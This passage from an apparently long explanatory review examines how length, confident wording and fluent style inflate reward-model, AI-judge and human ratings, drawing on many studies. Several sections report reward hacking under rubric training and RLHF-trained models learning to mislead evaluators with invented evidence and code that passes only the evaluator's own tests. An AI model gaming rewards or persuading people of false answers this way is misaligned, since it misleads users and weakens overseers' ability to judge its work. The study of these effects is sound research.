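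They also retested a published correction that subtracts the typical reward for an answer's length. Across answers to many prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to compare, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

A correction can also target several features at once. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to depend less on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Training Qwen3-4B with the unedited reward model lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words but barely changed their quality as judged by Claude Sonnet 5 (from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). With the edited reward model, answers averaged 285 words and quality rose to 4.53. Sycophancy also fell, so a length correction doesn't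 always make another bias worse. But a judge's overall rating could miss a loss of factual accuracy like the one on TriviaQA.

### Rubrics that reward coverage

Developers increasingly replace or supplement a single preference score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Some criteria award points for including something, such as a warning about a drug's side effects, while others award them for avoiding something, such as false statements. If most of the points are for including things, a longer answer has more chances to earn them.

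Suppose a model considers adding a claim that has a 10% chance of meeting an unmet criterion worth one point and a 30% chance of being false. If the rubric has no criterion about false statements, adding the claim raises the expected score by 0.1 points. If the rubric also gives one point for an answer with no false statements, adding the claim lowers the expected score by 0.2 points. But once the answer contains an error, that point is already lost, and further guesses raise the expected score again.

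*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training as they met more of the presence criteria. Across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer answers met more presence criteria, but length was essentially unrelated to the absence criteria. On the health benchmark HealthBench, answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The paper notes that more claims create more chances for error, but it doesn't establish that the rubric caused the growth.

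Training with rubrics can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), another study of health questions, it cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364 with the paper's own rubrics, and to 425 with rubrics written by people. The original model wrote long answers, so there was more to cut.

Length can affect rubric scores in evaluation as well as training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same cases, then used the results to adjust ten models' scores for length. The paper cautions that this doesn't remove the influence of length, since the adjustment is estimated from only two of the ten models. The instructions also changed the content of the answers, so the adjustment may remove credit for useful detail.

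### Is length a substitute for being right?

RLHF that rewards length could also lengthen answers most where the model is weakest. If the reward depends on both correctness and length, training can raise it on some questions by making the answers correct. On questions beyond the model's ability, training can't do this, but it can still easily raise the reward by making answers longer. Length would then become a better warning sign of unreliability, whereas it becomes a worse one if RLHF lengthens all answers equally.

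A direct test would sort questions by whether training can improve the model's accuracy on them, then compare how much RLHF lengthens the answers in each group. None of the experiments above did this. *R²PO* (2026) provides the closest evidence, comparing answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212.

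That is weak support, because if training taught the model to solve some of the easier problems, the remaining wrong answers would come from harder problems and be longer on average, even if the model's habits hadn't changed. The paper attributes the growth to GRPO's division by length, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer and so could lengthen wrong answers even without a reward for length.

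There is somewhat better evidence that length affects scores more when the *reward model* is bad at judging correctness. DeBERTa, which scored padded solutions so highly, performed at chance in telling right solutions from wrong ones. In Singhal and colleagues' study, the reward model for WebGPT was the least accurate, and its scores correlated most strongly with length. But the pattern isn't consistent, since Stack's reward model was less accurate than RLCD's and depended less on length. If reward models do rely more on length when they can't judge correctness, RLHF would encourage long answers to hard questions, including some that the language model could have learned to answer.

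### When more detail is better

A preference for longer answers can be justified, because detail can be useful. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six language-model judges graded answers against rubrics and rewarded completeness rather than length. Longer answers to a given question scored higher because they met more of the criteria (the median rank correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge). But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875.

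It is hard to say how much of a reward model's length preference is a mistake. Balancing the WebGPT data by length reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Length might have been a useful sign of quality, or the annotators might have had a length bias that the reward model copied. The drop is consistent with both explanations, because accuracy measures agreement with the same kind of human labels.

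Fein and colleagues avoid the problem by using mathematics, where correctness isn't a matter of taste. They require only that padding a correct solution not change how often it outscores a wrong one. A reward model may reasonably score a correct 477-word solution to a simple sum below a correct 171-word one, but scoring it below a wrong solution is harder to defend. Open-ended questions have no equally clear standard, because the reader may have wanted the extra detail.

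## Human raters: length, style and missed errors

Many reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so a preference for length may start with those people. They may want the detail in longer answers, or they may be unable to tell which answer is right and choose the one that looks better. Only in the second case would a long, false answer have an advantage over a short, true answer that the same person could have checked.

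### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, which most reward models also use, turns the votes into a score for each language model. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group then running the site, added style to the calculation. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the score difference between models A and B in that formula becomes

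*β*ᴬ − *β*ᴮ + *γ* · *z*,

where *β* is a model's strength, *z* lists the style differences between the two answers, and *γ* gives the weight of each difference. The features are the length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the sum for the two answers and then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

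The weights depend on which features the calculation includes:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If each feature is normalised to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model 56% of the time. With the same advantage in lists, it wins only 51% of the time. Lists seem to matter more when length is not controlled for, presumably because longer answers contain more of them.

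These are small effects on a single vote, but many models had similar scores, so the ranking changed noticeably:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same with both controls. On hard prompts it moved up from fourth to third.

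Because the calculation estimates a separate strength for each model, the weight on length comes from differences between votes, not simply from better models writing more. A model tends to do better when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's. This may still be because the longer answer is better. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which might both lengthen an answer and improve it. In that case, style control would take away credit the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and hopes to run randomised trials.

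### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the leaderboard. Meta had optimised this version for chat, and it differed from the one developers could download. The Decoder reported that the chat version dropped to fifth with style control on.

The site published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Meta had a partial defence, because the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and the model's name included "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But nothing indicated that the results didn't apply to the public version. That version came 32nd when the site added it, according to a post quoted in Tech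 Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. In a later interview, also quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy".

Length and formatting explain little of the gap between the two versions, since the experimental one was still fifth after the correction. Tone may explain some of the rest. When Arena later extended style control to emoji and sentiment, the experimental Maverick fell in rank again. Grok-3 also fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. But Meta's tuning may also have made the answers more useful, which rankings alone can't rule out.

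Maverick was a conspicuous case of a wider problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site, and argues that unequal access to the site's data lets developers overfit their models to the leaderboard. The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

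### Length control for AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is faster and cheaper than collecting votes. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Developers could raise their win rate just by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore introduced a correction similar to the Arena's. The correction predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

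The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024). This suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because the Arena had no style control at the time.

The correction didn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama 3 model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the target length of its answers, though some of that difference could be real differences in quality. AI judges also have biases that don't depend on length. Arena (2026) found that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with measures of world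 knowledge or safety, so a ranking corrected for length can still be a poor guide to accuracy.

### Style and facts on the Arena in 2026

Arena still uses style control when turning votes into scores, according to its *FAQ*. Style control seems to have been the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, when LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that the search leaderboard would default to scores without it because style had different effects there. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also controls for length, formatting and how long the answer took to load.

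None of this helps when voters don't realise that the answer they prefer is false. In July 2026 Arena therefore introduced a ranking that combines votes with checks of individual claims. The checks covered more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. Factuality has a default weight of 25%, which Arena says is enough to keep inaccurate models from reaching the top. However, Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that users have to switch this ranking on, so the standard ranking still depends on what voters notice.

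### Programmers and ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues studied what programmers notice in ChatGPT's answers. They first put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answers and other sources. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and classed 77% as verbose, meaning they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. Far more accurate models have since replaced GPT-3.5, so the 52% is only of historical interest.

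It is tempting to conclude from these two figures that ChatGPT was wordy because it was out of its depth. The breakdown by type of question points the other way:

| Questions | Answers with errors | Verbose answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most viewed | 45% | 84% |
| Average views | 54% | 74% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 72% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 83% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 58% | 71% |

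ChatGPT was wordier on popular and older questions, where it was also more accurate. Kabir and colleagues suggest that it had more information about these topics and added lengthy details. Among questions of similar popularity and age, verbose answers could still have been wrong more often than concise ones. The researchers noticed more irrelevant material in answers based on a misunderstanding of the question.

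Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, took part in the user study. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run code and search the web, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. This produced 56 pairs of ratings. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. The exact counts are unclear, since the published 34.82% would be 19.5 of the 56 pairs.

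Of the ChatGPT answers that the programmers preferred, 77% were wrong. However, the researchers had picked eight questions for the study, and ChatGPT's answers to five of them (62.5%) were wrong, so even programmers who chose at random would mostly have ended up with wrong answers when they chose ChatGPT. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 62.5% and 77% could easily be chance.

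The programmers didn't simply reward length, either. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 against 3.21), more concise and more useful, but about equally comprehensive. When they missed an error, seven of the twelve attributed it to ChatGPT's logical, readable explanations and six to their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between missed errors and familiarity with the topic, though a study this small could easily miss one. The programmers often missed errors that they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation.

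### Training a model on approval

If people miss certain kinds of errors, training a model to win their approval could teach it to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two tasks. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem.

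The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. The answers covered 250 questions per task.

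| | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

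The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the middle column, evaluators did worse than chance. The last two rows compare wrong answers from before and after training, using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

Evaluators did worse after RLHF even though they tried just as hard. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes before and after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The imperfect reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and approval of wrong answers rose much less.

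After training on the imperfect rewards, the reading model made fewer self-contradictory arguments, and evaluators found its invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier one failed early.

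Wen and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of length, so their study is about persuasive errors in general. Both models have only 7 billion parameters, and much stronger ones have superseded them. Evaluators had three minutes, and most people can't read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, in that time, so many must have relied heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they might have caught more errors.

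### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers directly. They told five models, including Llama 2 13B, to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious and uncertain way. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. Paid annotators, who didn't see these instructions, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. These are the results without refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction:

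| Instruction | Annotators found factual errors | Researchers found factual errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported errors least often in assertive answers, where the researchers found them most often. If the researchers' sample is representative, the number of errors annotators reported was more than half the actual number in cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

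The annotators' figures are firmer than the researchers'. Hosking and colleagues checked about 300 answers across five instructions, two of which concerned complexity, and their percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Even if it is real, the wording may not be the cause, because they noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. They also knew what they were testing. But even if both kinds of answer were equally accurate, the annotators still reported three times as many errors in the cautious ones.

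Difficult vocabulary didn't have this effect. Annotators found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in complex language, a difference that wasn't significant.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between perceived assertiveness and quality. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to penalise hedging, and all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did penalise it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which had been trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They consider this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

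### Do raters want detail, or can they not check?

People would vote for longer answers in either case, so those votes can't settle this. Studies that ask people whether an answer is correct are more informative. Someone who enjoys detail may prefer a long answer, but has no reason to call a false answer true, especially when correct judgements pay more, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study.

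The programming results are the best evidence that raters rely on whatever they can check. Raters approved more of the wrong programs because those programs passed the few tests they had time to write, which was close to what the training had rewarded. A preference for detail or elegant prose can't explain the extra approvals, since the programs had become less readable.

Hosking and colleagues told their annotators to use Wikipedia or Google, but the annotators probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for several kinds of error. At the reported median pay of more than £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes per pair. They also seem to have let their general impression of an answer determine how they rated specific errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these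 answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false.

There is also evidence that raters like detail. In the same study, a separate group rated answers for overall quality and preferred longer ones, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study also mentioned comprehensiveness as a reason for choosing ChatGPT. But raters can't mark an answer down for an error they don't notice, so these ratings may partly reflect a failure to check.

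In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked people to rate deliberately flawed answers. They scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The same ambiguity arises here, because the raters may have cared more about length and grammar than about truth, or they may have noticed a missing paragraph more easily than a false date. An experiment could separate these explanations by marking the false claims before people vote. If raters still chose the longer answer, their reason would be something other than its apparent accuracy.

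## What readers infer from long and fluent answers

Someone who votes for a long answer may like it without believing it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely they thought a language model's answers were to be right. The 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, read the model's explanations of its answers and gave an estimate for each of 40 questions.

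GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. (The paper calls the last model GPT-4o, but its methods section lists GPT-4o mini.) All three models are now old. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. On a broader sample of trivia, GPT-4o got 85% right. The questions were therefore near the edge of the models' competence, where readers most need to tell good answers from bad ones.

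### Confidence that readers can't see

The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence, which the participants did not see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities that a model assigned to the four option letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

One measure of the match between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error. It groups the estimates into bands, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

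ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where *n*ₘ of the *N* estimates fall in band *m*. Suppose a reader gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, of which 60% are right, and gives 10 answers a 50% chance, of which half are right. The error is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225.

The AUROC here scores how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for the models' ordinary explanations:

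| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Readers of answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o the calibration gap was small, partly because the model underestimated its own accuracy. But readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Readers who thought they knew the subject weren't clearly better at it. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an AUROC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest.

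The explanations gave readers little help in judging whether an answer was correct. The researchers gave each model its own answer and asked for an explanation of it, so the models produced supporting text for wrong answers as well as right ones. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens without such a prompt, because once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

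### Longer explanations of the same answers

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations altered through prompting to express one of three degrees of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") at one of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about 9 words, stated only the answer and the degree of certainty.

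Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no explanation, with a Bayes factor above 100. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

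The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and there was moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of whether the model was right, which added noise to the readers' estimates.

Each model's answer was fixed before it wrote any explanation, so long explanations were no more likely than short ones to accompany a right answer. Readers' added confidence in the long ones was therefore unjustified on average. But the long explanations were not necessarily verbose in the strict sense, because they could contain extra reasons.

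In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the model has to identify what the two then have in common, which is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation was that collisions conserve velocity, which is false. Its long explanation was based on the carts sticking together and on their different masses, which rule out equal momentum or kinetic energy. A reader who knew some physics would have good reason to prefer the long explanation.

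Padding can make a text more persuasive without adding reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study of scientific peer review by Goldberg and others (2023), in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information as shorter ones.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Readers also trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for every model. A model could therefore help readers by sounding sure only when its internal confidence is high.

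Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the estimates whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Readers' AUROC rose from 0.589 to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, from 0.602 to 0.652 for PaLM 2, and from 0.593 to 0.689 for GPT-4o, which closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between the readers and the models. Calibration error also fell, to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM 2, and 0.111 for GPT-4o.

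The simulated results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged 0.649 across all the thresholds they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations. Results were similar in a further experiment, in which 81 people read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less sure.

*Wrong with Confidence* found that ordinary hedging is a much weaker sign of error. The difference is that Steyvers and colleagues based the hedges on the model's probabilities, not its writing habits. A drawback of their method is that a model told to sound unsure may make up a reason for doubt. When told to be unsure about the carts, GPT-3.5 wrote that they might be moving in different directions, even though they were stuck together.

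Better judgements of the model didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An accurate "I am not sure" is most useful to someone who can look up the answer, but these participants could rely only on their own knowledge.

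### More arguments and more facts

Steyvers and colleagues think their participants read the explanations superficially and treated length as a cue to accuracy. Psychologists had found something similar decades earlier. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for requiring a comprehensive exam before graduation. Some students believed the exam could affect them, while others believed it would be introduced too late to do so.

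Students with nothing at stake found nine arguments about an exam more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. For students who might have to take the exam, the quality of the arguments mattered more and their number mattered less. These students were thinking about the content of the arguments, so adding weak ones did little to persuade them.

People may fail to see through a long answer even when the subject matters to them. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, careful thought requires ability as well as motivation. Students can evaluate an argument about exams, but a patient reading about a cancer drug may care a great deal and still be unable to tell a sound claim from a false one. The number of claims may be one of the few things the patient can judge.

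*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested on a much larger scale whether packing in facts makes models more persuasive. The experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which made the models about 27% more persuasive than they were with a basic instruction to persuade.

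The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, so the share of inaccurate claims rose from 22% to 38%. If the instruction also doubled the number of claims, people would have seen about three and a half times as many inaccurate ones.

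GPT-4o's long biographies also lose accuracy when the model has to supply more facts, though on a smaller scale. Hackenburg and colleagues add evidence that the extra claims can persuade people even as accuracy falls. People may have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, so this doesn't mean that the false claims were more persuasive than the true ones. A change in political opinion is also a less direct measure of trust than the probability estimates that Steyvers and colleagues collected, because people can change their opinion without believing every claim.

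### Smooth delivery and hard words

A speaker can also make a good impression with almost no content. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to play "Dr Myron L. Fox", an expert on applying mathematical game theory to the education of physicians. They coached him to combine humour and warmth with double talk, invented words and contradictions. The 55 people in his three audiences, mostly experienced educators and mental health professionals, rated the lecture favourably.

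The study had no comparison lecture, so it can't show how much the delivery added. It also didn't establish what the audience thought it had learned. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original recording to new groups of students. These students also enjoyed the lecture, but when the researchers asked them directly, they did not believe they had learned much from it. Approval of a speaker is therefore weak evidence that the audience accepts the content.

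Using long words to sound clever can make a writer seem less intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced words in university application essays with longer synonyms. The more words Oppenheimer replaced, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant. Readers also rated an author as less intelligent when they read the more complex of two published translations of the same passage by Descartes, so clumsy substitutions probably don't fully explain the first result. A font that was hard to read also lowered the ratings, which suggests that the cause was the effort of reading.

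Oppenheimer's experiments varied how difficult the text was, not its length or the number of arguments, so the findings don't necessarily conflict with the idea that longer messages or more arguments impress people. Chatbots usually write long answers in sentences that are easy to read, so their answers can benefit from both length and fluency, while equally long answers in tangled prose might not.

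### Fluent, friendly and wrong

In a 2026 experiment, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands recruited people who had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings* and showed them answers that were either fluent or curt and either correct or wrong. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, participants rated a fluent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information.

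The quiz makes this result more striking, since these readers should have been able to recognise many of the errors. The tie shows that good prose can make up for errors in a reader's overall rating, but it doesn't show that readers missed those errors. Suppose a curt, wrong answer scores 3, and fluency and correctness each add one point. A fluent, wrong answer and a curt, correct one would then both score 4, even though readers had penalised every error.

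A conversational manner can also make false health advice more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

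Liao and Sundar also tested ways of encouraging people to check. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to verify the answer, which nearly half did when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the button may not have caused the whole drop. Because the assistant's information was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at spotting errors or just raises their trust in everything.

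*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used both right and wrong answers, which makes it possible to separate these effects. The 199 participants each got six difficult factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and were due to see three right answers and three wrong ones. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

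Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to discuss the topic further. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (a coefficient of 0.72, *p* = 0.030). But the coefficient was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66, *p* = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, not specifically worse at detecting errors.

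The warm chatbot had no significant effect on accuracy. Each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The analysis also controlled for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which they reported only after answering. If warmth changed that impression, the coefficients leave out part of its effect.

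The participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person, as 82 of the 199 participants opened pages from ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People were no more likely to open such pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so any differences between the right and wrong answers didn't prompt them to check the wrong ones more often.

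All three of these experiments varied fluency or manner, not length, so their results shouldn't count as evidence that readers trust longer answers. Length wasn't held entirely constant, though, because the warm chatbot's opening and closing lines made its answers slightly longer. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report that politeness reduced reliance on false answers among people taking a difficult quiz. Politeness isn't the same as warmth, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about the warm chatbot, but the two results together count against assuming that any friendly manner misleads readers.

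### When students have to use the answer

A long explanation may seem convincing to someone who only has to judge it but fail someone who needs to understand it. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between students on an undergraduate AI course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini, which the students used mostly for help with programming assignments. The researchers found 1,718 cases in which a student was still confused after an earlier reply, then compared the tutor's next reply with what the student wrote afterwards.

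The replies averaged 442 words. For each additional 100 words, the odds that the student showed understanding were 20% lower (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.89), and the odds that the student was confused again were 10% higher (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 1.03 to 1.19). Students showed understanding in 11.7% of all cases, and 20% lower odds would correspond to about 9.6%.

The contrast is larger between the extremes:

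| Length of the tutor's reply | Student showed understanding | Student was confused again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest quarter | 16.2% | 20.8% |
| Longest quarter | 6.1% | 30.1% |

A concrete example, comparison or analogy was associated with about twice the odds of understanding (odds ratio 2.08), after controlling for length. Only 5.2% of the replies contained one. Encouraging or sympathetic language had no detectable link with understanding or renewed confusion. The content of a reply therefore seems to matter as well as its length, so a short reply without an example isn't necessarily better than a longer one with an example.

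The link between length and confusion may not be causal. A harder problem could both lead the tutor to write a longer reply and confuse the student, just as hard questions could explain why reasoning models write long traces before wrong answers. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend experiments that vary length and examples separately.

Their measure of understanding is also loose. It counts students who moved on to a new topic without expressing further confusion, some of whom may have given up. Another language model labelled the conversations, and its labels agreed less closely with those of human annotators on changes of topic (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.67) than on confusion (0.92 to 0.95). The result for renewed confusion is therefore more secure than the one for understanding, although renewed confusion is less strongly associated with length.

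### When volume passes for authority

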